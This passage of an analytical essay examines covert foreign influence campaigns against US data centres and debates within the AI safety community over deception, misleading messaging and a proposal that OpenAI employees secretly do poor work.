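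The operators had reasons other than AI safety for opposing American data centres. OpenAI thinks those in the first group worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They also tried to get ChatGPT to insult Chinese dissidents abroad. In 2022, another network of fake accounts attacked the mining company Lynas over a rare earths plant it planned to build in Texas. Analysts concluded that the aim was to protect China's dominance of the rare earths market by damaging a competitor, and OpenAI suspects the data centre campaign had a similar aim.

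This difference in motive limits the comparison. A sincere advocate might write better posts because she would know her audience and care about the subject, but exposure would harm her more than it harmed a Chinese contractor.

### Two hundred accounts out of two hundred thousand

On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. X didn't say what the others were doing, but some people used the larger number anyway. Chris Stewart, a former congressman, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards. He told Deseret News (2026) that the number of accounts was "not just 200; it's probably 200,000", which goes far beyond what X had announced.

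People could also easily count the same campaign twice. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that X's sample images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report. The two companies therefore probably found parts of one network, so their announcements aren't two independent discoveries.

Both companies have an interest in data centres being built, so neither is a neutral investigator. OpenAI needs them, and its report describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI businesses also depend on them, as Walker (2026) points out in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. These interests don't make the findings false. OpenAI reported that the campaign failed, which a company wouldn't do if it only wanted to frighten people. But outsiders can check very little of X's account, because X published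 a few examples and no list.

Independent researchers used to do that checking. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of fake networks removed by social media companies between 2019 and 2024. She worked there and is defending her own field, which politicians attacked as a cover for censorship until the observatory closed. But she reasonably asks how much attention the 200 accounts in X's announcement received, and whether they formed a dedicated campaign or were a small part of a much larger spam operation.

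### How much the fake accounts achieved

DiResta warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" and cites figures from an earlier case. In October 2022 Twitter (now X) gave researchers the posts of six fake networks aimed at the American midterm elections. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 per cent, had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 likes, replies and other responses, so an occasional post can reach a real audience. But likes can overstate a post's reach, since accounts in a network often like one another's posts.

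Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity behind X's announcement and found that the network had essentially no audience, according to DiResta. He had been sceptical since the spring. In Morning Edition's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, he said of a Chinese campaign against data centres, "We haven't found much". He couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to do so, because real people were already making the case.

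The social media analysts at Graphika reached a similar view after tracking the subject for a year. According to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, they concluded that Americans were leading the argument. They had seen no organised or large-scale foreign campaign, with two possible exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money.

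Alethea reported more alarming findings. It counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, about four a day. It also found disinformation from a Russian operation known as Storm-1516, which set up an imitation of the news site TechCrunch to claim that an earthquake would strike near an Armenian data centre within 35 days.

However, most of the 700 items were neither secret nor false. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) notes that nearly all of Alethea's examples involve foreign outlets translating or reposting American journalism, often for readers outside the United States. A Chinese state newspaper that repeats a Reuters story about electricity bills may well want to embarrass America, but it publishes under its own name, and repeating the story doesn't make it less accurate.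 Alethea told Richards that its analysis didn't try to measure impact and that it would be dishonest to suggest otherwise. Its published warning about "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" is therefore a prediction.

Americans disliked data centres long before OpenAI published its report. In March 2026 Gallup found that 71 per cent would oppose one where they lived, including 75 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans, according to Roth (2026). Only 53 per cent would oppose a nuclear power plant. Opposition to data centres may have grown since. University of Pennsylvania researchers found 61 per cent opposed in early August, up 12 points from February and March, as Walker reports. That puts their earlier figure at about 49 per cent, when Gallup's was 71, so the exact level depends a good deal on how the pollster asks.

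The Chinese accounts are unlikely to have caused that 12-point rise. Among roughly 260 million American adults, it amounts to about 31 million more people opposed. If the fake accounts had reached 10,000 real people and persuaded every one of them, opposition would have risen by about four thousandths of a point. Other possible causes in the same months include higher electricity bills and bitter local disputes over particular sites.

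Nobody has shown that the accounts moved opinion in either direction. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, and X hasn't released the data they would need. The posts may also have hardened a few readers' views without a detectable effect on likes or polls.

An advocate considering a similar hidden campaign would have few people left to persuade if most already agreed with her, and she could easily mistake the existing anger for her own success. Researchers quoted by CyberScoop make that point about state propagandists who attach themselves to popular causes. The data centre case gives almost no evidence about how such a campaign would work for a cause with little public support, as stopping AI development altogether may be.

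Exposure hasn't ended such efforts either. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published on 30 October, described accounts that posed as American voters before the midterm elections and were linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network. The accounts still got most of their engagement from one another. But their operators had apparently taken over an established account with more than 200,000 followers, which would give them an audience that the data centre accounts never had.

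### Blaming China for local opposition

Supporters of data centres were blaming China for opposition to them before OpenAI had published anything. In early May, officials in Box Elder County, Utah, approved the Stratos Project, a 40,000-acre data centre. Hundreds of residents protested. On 11 May Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian investor and television personality behind the project, told Fox Business viewers that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party, according to the complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. OLeary* (2026). The supposed cells were Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates.

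Both denied it. According to the alliance's communications director, O'Leary had said that millions of dollars were flowing from the Communist Party. But Morning Edition reporters found that the nonprofit's tax documents listed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade. Its staff laughed at the accusation and made a fundraising video that showed a hammer and sickle while asking Utahns for donations.

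On 25 June O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that either group, or the people he had named, received money from China or its Communist Party (Fortune, 2026). The groups and several of their members sued him and Fox News for defamation in July. O'Leary's spokesman said that O'Leary had clarified his remarks weeks earlier and that the groups had refused his offer to speak to them. Fox says it corrected the record on every programme where he had made the claim. O'Leary and Fox intend to fight the suit, according to KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News*.

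Others made claims similar to O'Leary's. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". That month the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes cryptocurrency, published a report alleging that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups were working together against data centres. The report offered little direct evidence, and several of the groups it named denied receiving any Chinese funding. Pro-AI organisations said they had been tracking a large number of messages from what they believed were foreign bots, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026).

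On 4 June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" that Chinese-linked campaigns were partly responsible for opposition to data centers (Portuondo 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). They relied partly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute.

OpenAI published its findings six days later, the same day Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party". Cotton (2026) granted that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources. According to the Washington Free Beacon, he and other lawmakers were citing an earlier report. OpenAI's findings therefore didn't prompt the demand for an investigation, but they did give people who already suspected China concrete evidence to cite.

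After X's announcement in August, Senator Dave McCormick said that China was manipulating the debate because "they want us to lose". On 31 August Trump wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to The Western Journal's *X Caught a 200K-Account Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Panic* (2026). China may be pleased with the movement, but that doesn't show that China created it.

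DiResta fears that politicians will use foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss sincere opponents, as some on the left did with Russian bots after 2016. Roth thinks the suspicion could spread from critics of data centres to critics of AI in general, and that critics may keep quiet for fear of being called foreign agents. Sincere peace activists had the same trouble in the 1980s, when their opponents could cite real Soviet operations.

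The fear is reasonable, but the evidence so far suggests the accusation hasn't worked very well. In the Pennsylvania survey, opposition was higher in August than it had been before OpenAI's June report. Even people who want more data centres have warned against the tactic. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who wants developers to explain the technology's benefits better, told Deseret News it was an overstatement to say the Chinese Communist Party was driving the debate. Stewart, although he had talked about 200,000 accounts, said developers couldn't tell a community that it had been duped and that none of its worries were real.

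The two Utah groups could resist the accusation because they apparently had nothing to hide. They could invite reporters to look at their finances, make fun of O'Leary and take him to court. All of that would have been much riskier if a campaigner worried about human extinction, with no connection to China, had been secretly paying for their work. A defendant in a defamation suit can demand documents, which would probably have shown her payments. O'Leary would still have been wrong about China, but he could have said with some justification that the opposition wasn't what it seemed.

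### Whether the industry's conduct would excuse the same

An advocate could conclude from all this that her opponents have already abandoned honest argument. O'Leary accused named people of working for a foreign government and later admitted that he couldn't support the accusation. She might ask why she should be more careful than he was.

Scott Alexander's test allows breaking a norm only when it has collapsed so badly that anyone who keeps it will lose to opponents who break it. The Utah case doesn't meet that test. Reporters checked O'Leary's claim, Fox corrected it, he backed down within seven weeks, and a court will consider whether he owes damages, which suggests the norm still has some force. His opponents were also winning while staying honest.

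O'Leary at least spoke under his own name, and viewers could find out that he had money in the project. Hidden sponsorship by AI companies would be closer to what a covert campaigner has in mind. Oil, drug and drinks companies have used it, through the front groups featured in Pfau's experiment. If an AI company secretly paid for a citizens' group that praised data centres, the advocate could fairly complain that the company was deceiving the public and that her side was at a disadvantage.

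The advocate could also respond honestly, by exposing the company as the sponsor. The company would probably lose some credibility, as the sponsors did in Pfau's experiment. She could withstand the questions that followed if her own funding were public. But if she also had a hidden sponsor, the company could expose it, and the public might reasonably conclude that nobody in the argument was sincere.

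An industry lobbyist could use the same excuse, arguing that Chinese accounts posing as Americans were already criticising data centres, so a few fake supporters would only restore the balance. He could do this without showing that local opponents had anything to do with those accounts, just as the advocate could do so without showing that the whole AI industry approved of O'Leary.

### What open opposition achieved

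The data centre dispute in Box Elder County suggests that open opposition can still work. Residents demonstrated, and five of them sued with help from Alliance for a Better Utah, claiming that officials hadn't properly consulted them. Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, had hurried the project towards approval, but he then raised concerns about it, and O'Leary agreed to cut it to a quarter of its original size. Voters removed Adams anyway in June, partly because of anger about the data centre. By then only 26 per cent of voters supported the project and 60 per cent opposed it, according to a poll by Deseret News and the Hinckley Institute.

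Across the United States, similar local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion in potential investment, according to figures from the tracking group Data Center Watch cited in The Next Web (2026). The House Republicans who blamed China cited an estimate that opponents had held up about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Walker reports that officials of both parties have increasingly backed moratoriums, and that several Wall Street banks have recently listed political opposition as a risk to the whole AI sector.

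These totals combine cancelled projects with others that may only start a few months late, and "potential investment" includes money that companies might never have spent. Data centres also fall behind schedule for ordinary logistical reasons, so opponents didn't cause every delay. Even so, dozens of projects were disrupted, while the covert campaign got hardly any likes.

This comparison of open and covert methods isn't quite fair, though. The residents had votes, standing to sue and a county commission they could complain to, and the Chinese operators had none of those. A covert campaigner in Utah could have had them too, at least through the neighbours she was secretly helping. But the comparison does show that open opponents of data centres weren't helpless, so someone who wanted to block these projects couldn't have defended deception as a last resort.

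Advocates worried about extinction have a different goal from the residents, whom a developer can sometimes satisfy without building any less. Utah, for example, requires large data centres to produce their own electricity on site, and other states are considering the same rule. Deseret News suggests that this could make power cheaper for residents. If it did, many of them might drop their opposition, but the data centres would still train the same AI systems. Companies can also build elsewhere, as Trump suggested in his August post when he wrote that there were "plenty of other places that want them".

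There are far fewer recorded open efforts against the danger itself. The main ones are the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Anthropic's decision to delay its next model for safety reasons. The delay shows that a leading company can hold back without anyone deceiving or threatening it, but its competitors have no duty to wait.

Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years could accept everything in this record and still believe that open advocacy will be too slow. The data centre disputes don't show that she is wrong, because blocking a building in Utah is far easier than getting several governments to restrain their most valuable industry. But even if she is right, that is no reason to expect covert pressure to succeed. The Chinese operators probably had government clients, and they could fail in public without losing an election or a donor. They also chose a subject on which most Americans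 already agreed with them. An advocate working covertly for an international treaty would have none of these advantages.

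## What people in AI safety have argued and done

People in AI safety who write publicly about deceptive tactics mostly reject them. They disagree much more about what counts as deception. They have argued at length over a protest announcement that left out important facts and a proposal that OpenAI's staff should secretly do their jobs badly. These arguments are better evidence of their standards than general declarations, because they concern things people did or seriously proposed. Even so, public condemnation doesn't rule out private deception, because someone planning to deceive would also condemn deception in public.

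### Ethics in desperation

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post that announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity" and told readers they would probably die. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible plan for making advanced AI safe. It also claims, in his summary, that people should still try to raise the log odds of survival, and should think of that effort as dying with dignity. On a log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 counts about as much as raising it from one in 100 to two in 100. The post was partly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky endorsed a comment explaining that only the title and one answer were jokes.

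The post argues against abandoning ethics for desperate measures, even if tiny improvements in the chance of survival matter a great deal. As one reader summarised the argument, most people can't judge whether such a plan slightly improves that chance, and they tend to think it helps when it does harm.

A commenter answered that dignity won't matter if everyone is dead, because it exists only in human minds: "Nature grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try." The commenter would break moral rules to improve the odds by about one in 100,000, and had some hope for widespread propaganda. Yudkowsky asked how likely the schemes were to work, and the commenter admitted that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the commenter would then be doing something bad and almost certainly dying anyway, while damaging the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a lucky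 break.

Yudkowsky and the commenter agreed that survival was what mattered, since Yudkowsky measures dignity by the chance of survival. They disagreed about whether breaking the rules would improve that chance. Yudkowsky's answer works only if honest efforts still have some chance of success that a scandal could ruin. He thought that chance was very small, but the commenter's schemes were also very unlikely to succeed.

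Toby Ord had given similar advice in less desperate terms in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He warned readers not to exaggerate the risks, take irreversible steps alone or act without integrity, because one person's misconduct could discredit the whole cause.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after misusing billions of dollars of its customers' money, and the community saw how much damage one person could do. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers, and to AI safety projects connected with it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, responded to the collapse by writing that clear-thinking effective altruists should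 strongly oppose the idea that the end justifies the means.

People in AI safety have since cited FTX in arguments about much smaller deceptions, but they don't all draw the same lesson from it. If Bankman-Fried sincerely meant to do good, he is an example of the self-deception Yudkowsky described in 2008. One LessWrong commenter suspects he never cared much about doing good, in which case he shows how easily a fraudster can win a well-meaning community's trust.

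Sam Bankman-Fried's case also gives reason to distrust public statements about ethics. After FTX collapsed, he told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front.

### Whether hiding a belief is lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accuse many people in AI safety of lying without admitting it to themselves. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people privately think that all progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI) should stop, but publicly support milder policies because they fear that politicians will dismiss them as extreme. They avoid saying anything false, but Leahy and Alfour still call this lying because it predictably misleads others.

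Leahy and Gabe complained that others in the AI safety community had made their advocacy harder. These people had loudly praised "responsible scaling policies", under which a company ties further AI development to safety measures, and kept quieter about wanting a halt. As a result, Leahy and Gabe said, people often told them that theirs was a minority view. They thought advocates should be honest even when honesty seems to increase the danger, because lies have unexpected consequences and make lying more acceptable to the people around the liar.

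One critic called Leahy and Gabe's post itself misleading. Leahy and Gabe claimed that many people in AI safety believed there was more than a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying unless progress stopped. The critic thought that many of those people expected other policies to bring the risk below 10 per cent, so they weren't hiding any such belief. The post also treated a pause in building larger models as a halt to all AI progress, including progress in chips and software. Someone might want one and not the other, and have trouble explaining this to a politician in a sentence.

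The post singled out Paul Christiano for his silence. He replied that he had often said building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk if people could coordinate to do it. A colleague objected to the accusation of bad faith because such accusations make it almost impossible for two sides to work out who is right.

Critics also brought up Control AI, a campaign against responsible scaling policies. It had hired a truck to drive around London's Parliament Square, playing a video of Christiano's estimates of the danger. In mid-October its website listed no names, but it later identified its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. Christiano's colleague argued that people trying to change policy should say who they are, especially if they attack individuals. Another commenter thought this would rule out all anonymous political speech, which can protect people from unfair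 retaliation.

An unsigned website differs from the invented Americans who criticised data centres on X, because readers can see that no author is named and allow for it. But they couldn't see the site's connection with Conjecture, and might have mistaken two linked critics of the same policies for independent ones. By the standard in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, letting people make that mistake could count as lying.

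The commenter Eli Tyre agreed with most of what Leahy and Gabe wrote but described the behaviour more sympathetically. He thought many people in AI policy said things they believed and left out other beliefs that would sound too strange. For example, they argued for regulation by citing the danger of AI-designed biological weapons, which they did fear, without mentioning an AI takeover. Tyre would call it a lie only if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed. He guessed that many would do that, though he had no specific evidence.

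Other commenters tested Tyre's standard on testimony by Jason Matheny, then head of RAND. When a senator asked a panel about apocalyptic risks from AI, Matheny said he didn't know. One commenter thought this might qualify as a lie by Tyre's standard, assuming Matheny was more worried than he let on. Another watched the recording and pointed out that the senator had finished by asking how fast AI was advancing and when the harder problems might arrive, which Matheny could honestly have been unsure about. A third thought he had avoided the question without lying.

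The dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect selective emphasis. The critics had a recording and a transcript, but to detect it they would also have needed to know what Matheny privately believed.

Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, MIRI, has chosen to be blunt. In its public strategy, MIRI says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but water down the message in public. It gives two practical reasons for not doing the same: audiences recognise political manipulation, and only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants. Leahy and Alfour have likewise said that complete frankness can work remarkably well with politicians.

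These are mostly claims about what works, so better evidence about persuasion could weaken them. Even a frank campaign has to choose what to emphasise. One LessWrong commenter suspected that campaigners talk about stopping or controlling AI because almost everyone can support that, and avoid the more divisive question of whose values a powerful AI should serve. The commenter had seen outsiders notice the omission and assume a sinister motive.

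### The protest against OpenAI

On 12 February 2024 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, held a protest demanding that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon. The announcement said that OpenAI had quietly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and that a week later TIME had reported that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client. Both statements were true, but the announcement didn't mention that the work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons.

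Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, argued that the protest's messaging would lead readers to conclude that OpenAI had changed its rules to do military work. He thought this conclusion was false, because the usage policy covered only OpenAI's public services and had never prevented a separate contract with the Pentagon. Three participants told him after the protest that they were surprised to learn what the work was. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought the work might help Israel's military. Samin's test was that people should become more willing to support a protest as they learn more of the facts. His housemate had lost interest in attending after learning them.

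Elmore said she had made a mistake. Early drafts quoted OpenAI's charter, which sets out its mission, and she began calling the usage policy the "charter" as well. This made the accusation much more serious than the facts justified. She said she was horrified when she noticed, spent hours finding the places where she had said it, and told the protesters straight away.

Samin accepted that this was an honest mistake, but he objected to the impression that the corrected announcement still gave. Elmore replied that she knew the subject too well to realize that readers would assume the work involved weapons. The people who checked the text for her also knew the subject. She also thought that a harmless contract could lead to more dangerous ones, and that a flyer has little room for qualifications. Looking back, she would have removed the language implying that OpenAI was a hypocrite.

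Samin and Elmore never settled what she had known. Samin quoted messages from the end of January in which he warned her that people without context might think OpenAI was helping with offensive operations. Elmore said she had found his criticisms confusing and thought he was arguing that cybersecurity work was harmless. His messages show that she received a warning, but not that she understood it. He also accused her of making false claims about their conversations.

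The commenters mostly agreed that the announcement was misleading. One, Jason, who writes legal arguments for a living, said that if he had received the flyer knowing nothing about AI safety and later learned the facts, he probably wouldn't have listened to the organisation again. He added that readers who think both sides are distorting the facts tend to do nothing, which helps whoever already has more power. But he wouldn't call the announcement deceptive, because that word implies intent, and he suggested that Samin write "misleading" instead. Another commenter, who works on LessWrong, thought Elmore was wrong to treat a usage policy as a promise by OpenAI, because such policies mostly bind its customers. He also disliked that a movement for pausing AI used its supporters' presence as evidence of support for a different demand.

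They disagreed about what should follow. Samin wanted the community to develop ways to prevent such messages, such as having outsiders check the final version of a press release. He thought that misleading people would have been wrong even if the benefits seemed to outweigh the harms, and compared deciding by that kind of weighing to the decision-making behind the collapse of FTX. Another commenter called the affair "a massive storm in a teacup" and asked whether Samin wanted a central body to approve every press release. On this view, a community already enforces its standards by arguing in public about what people may do.

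Jason's suggestions were more practical. An organiser could show drafts to several kinds of reader, including people who know nothing about the subject, and ask what an opponent could truthfully reply that would make readers feel cheated. He also observed that it rarely works well to combine an inquiry into who is to blame with one into how to avoid the next mistake. Medicine and aviation encourage people to report errors by treating honest ones differently from misconduct. Samin had said he wanted to learn how to avoid future mistakes, but his post's title and tone invited an inquiry into blame.

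If Elmore's account is right, the selective emphasis was accidental. The community still responded severely, though the corrected announcement contained no false statements. This is some evidence that people in AI safety object to misleading messages even when these serve their cause. But an open protest by a named organiser is easy to criticise, and the response doesn't show that anyone would have discovered a secret campaign.

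### Secretly holding back work at OpenAI

Elmore's worry about where harmless contracts might lead looked more reasonable two years later, though that doesn't make the 2024 announcement more accurate. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI signed a new deal with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the military wouldn't use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman soon called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and said he was renegotiating it.

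The LessWrong post *OpenAI employees* dates from about the first week of March 2026, since its author describes the deal as that week's news. The author claimed that OpenAI's staff had a duty to "stop doing good work", a weaker claim than the one other people were making, that staff had a duty to quit. The author suggested that they could stay in their jobs, overlook faults, put in less effort, spend their time on office politics, and blame a colleague who had recently left if something went wrong.

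The author gave a strategic reason for this. Customers were cancelling their subscriptions in protest, but the cancellations would barely affect OpenAI because most of its money came from investors who hoped its systems would replace employees. The staff had little to fear, because anyone OpenAI fired could easily find another job.

Several readers objected on moral grounds. One wrote that every contract has a hidden clause in which each side promises that it isn't trying to cheat the other. An employee who secretly works against the company breaks that promise, and also deceives colleagues who think they are all on the same team. This reader had protested outside OpenAI's offices, and thought the decent thing for anyone there who no longer believed in the company was to quit.

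Defenders of the proposal answered, among other things, that employees agree to do certain work for pay and don't promise to serve all of their employer's interests. They said contracts state obligations explicitly so that nobody has to guess at hidden ones. The objector replied that OpenAI recruits people partly by asking them to believe in its mission, which creates a stronger expectation of loyalty than a waiter's job would. A defender replied that the mission is to benefit all of humanity, so an employee could be loyal to it while resisting Altman.

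The author replied that OpenAI had broken the agreement first, by turning from an open, charitable project into a profit-seeking company that now worked for the military. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the author thought it foolish to keep cooperating with someone who keeps betraying you. The objector called this a legitimate point that belonged in the original post. Another commenter warned that in repeated games where either side can make mistakes, players often feel that the other side keeps betraying them. Even if the company did betray its staff, the colleagues whom an employee would deceive or blame may have had nothing to do with it.

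The author pointed out that doing harmful work for pay also hurts people. A commenter answered that helping others would really conflict with keeping one's word if an employee had no honourable way out, but employees can leave. The commenter added that trustworthiness matters most with people one doesn't especially care about. Strangers have no reason to rely on someone who keeps promises only to friends.

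Some readers compared the proposal with working to rule, a form of protest in which employees do only what their contracts require. One thought working to rule was probably justified against an evil employer, since it needn't involve outright lies, but considered secretly damaging a company's software much harder to defend. This useful distinction counts against much of the proposal. A union that works to rule normally announces its grievance, so the employer can respond, whereas employees following the proposal would pretend to work normally and blame their failures on others.

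Another commenter had once considered joining OpenAI intending to do a bad job, and narrowly decided against it. But he thought it would be much worse to join honestly and later turn against the company while staying in the job. He reasoned that an employer can guard against impostors, but if sincere employees might secretly change sides, nobody can fully rely on anyone. This seems right about trust, although an infiltrator still deceives everyone from the first day.

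The readers also disagreed about whether the plan would reduce the danger. One argued that if only some employees worked badly, OpenAI's systems would become less safe without arriving much later. Another thought that weakening OpenAI could give the lead to Google DeepMind or xAI, Elon Musk's company, and that holding back safety research would be among the worst things anyone could do. A reader on the other side imagined a race in which the organisers randomly ban two of the three fastest runners, and argued that the winning time would probably be slower. This reader added that DeepMind might slow down voluntarily if it had less competition.

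The race comparison is sound if the leaders are far ahead of everyone else and the remaining leader isn't much more reckless than the others. But unlike banned runners, OpenAI's researchers could join the remaining competitor. Neglecting faults in an AI company is also dangerous because an employee can't always tell which faults affect safety.

Nobody in the discussion reported that any employee had followed the advice. The author stood by the main point but admitted writing the post quickly, and asked whether to take it down and write a better one.

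### Leaving, refusing and speaking out

OpenAI's robotics hardware chief, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the same deal and said so publicly, according to Low (2026), in *OpenAI's Robotics Hardware Chief Quits Over Pentagon Deal*. The public could see what she objected to and decide whether they agreed. If an employee protested by secretly doing bad work, the public wouldn't learn of her objection, and her manager might just think she was bad at her job.

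Resigning openly can be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he gave up shares worth 85 per cent of his family's wealth to avoid signing an agreement not to criticise the company. This made his warning more believable, since few people would give up so much money to say something they didn't believe. OpenAI dropped such agreements after they became public.

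Employees can also oppose their company's decisions from within. *Why I left Google DeepMind* recounts its writer's campaign inside Google against selling its services to US immigration enforcement agencies, and his later attempt to prevent a military AI deal. He does not claim to have succeeded.

Whistleblowers may have to gather evidence secretly, but they can ask openly for rules that protect them. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* describes a letter that current and former AI company employees published in 2024, asking for a way to act when their employers endangered safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a discouraging pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety team, its idealistic members speak out, and the company disbands the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

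None of these people stopped a company from developing AI, but they didn't discredit the employees who stayed and argued openly. More than 1,000 of those employees later signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If executives suspected that employees who worried about AI were secretly doing poor work on purpose, they would have a reason to take those employees off important projects, and fewer people with such worries would be in a position to sign.

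Outsiders can apply pressure openly too. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions* argues that OpenAI depends so heavily on new investment that a united campaign to hold it liable for harm could make it fail. Its author shares some of the anger in the post to OpenAI's staff but recommends honest means. The forecast of failure looks less plausible now, since OpenAI has kept raising money and releasing more powerful models.

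### How widespread the rejection is

Some insiders think the AI safety community is less honest than its statements suggest. In a LessWrong discussion, one of them compared it with political parties, large corporations, religions and several other kinds of group. He thought a person was more likely to meet a deliberate plan to mislead them in AI safety than in any of the others except AI companies and the US military. Politicians and preachers may say more false things, but in his experience they seldom plan in detail how to change a particular person's beliefs. He thought people in AI safety were unusually good at such planning and that many of them believed good results justified it.

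He cited FTX's dealings with its auditors and creditors as an example. He added that while FTX was giving away large sums, people started projects on dubious grounds to appeal to it, and he believed that people were still doing a lot of bad research in the hope of grants from another large funder.

A reader with ten years in the community replied that he had never seen this kind of planning. His own organisation works hard to explain AI risk well to policymakers, testing explanations on volunteers and changing whatever confuses them, but it also tries to state its real beliefs, including its uncertainties. He considered FTX too extreme a case to be evidence of what was routine. The critic conceded that he hadn't shown his examples were typical, but thought most people did the careful planning without the commitment to honesty.

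They disagreed partly about who belongs to the community. The critic estimated that about half of its members work for AI companies, and suspected that the other man wasn't counting the people who behaved worst. Another participant thought self-deception was more common than deliberate lying. When people notice that a claim would help their cause, they may stop questioning it and then repeat it sincerely.

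Both men spoke only from their own experience, and each had mostly seen the parts of the community he chose to spend time in. The evidence that people in AI safety reject deception is mainly what they have published, and a covert actor would publish the same things. Votes on LessWrong are slightly better evidence, because they are anonymous and so can't earn the voter a reputation for honesty. One participant in the "Death with Dignity" discussion complained of heavy downvoting there, and at least two readers said they had downvoted the proposal to OpenAI's staff. But voters may also have wanted to keep embarrassing ideas off the site, and someone willing to act alone wouldn't need their approval.
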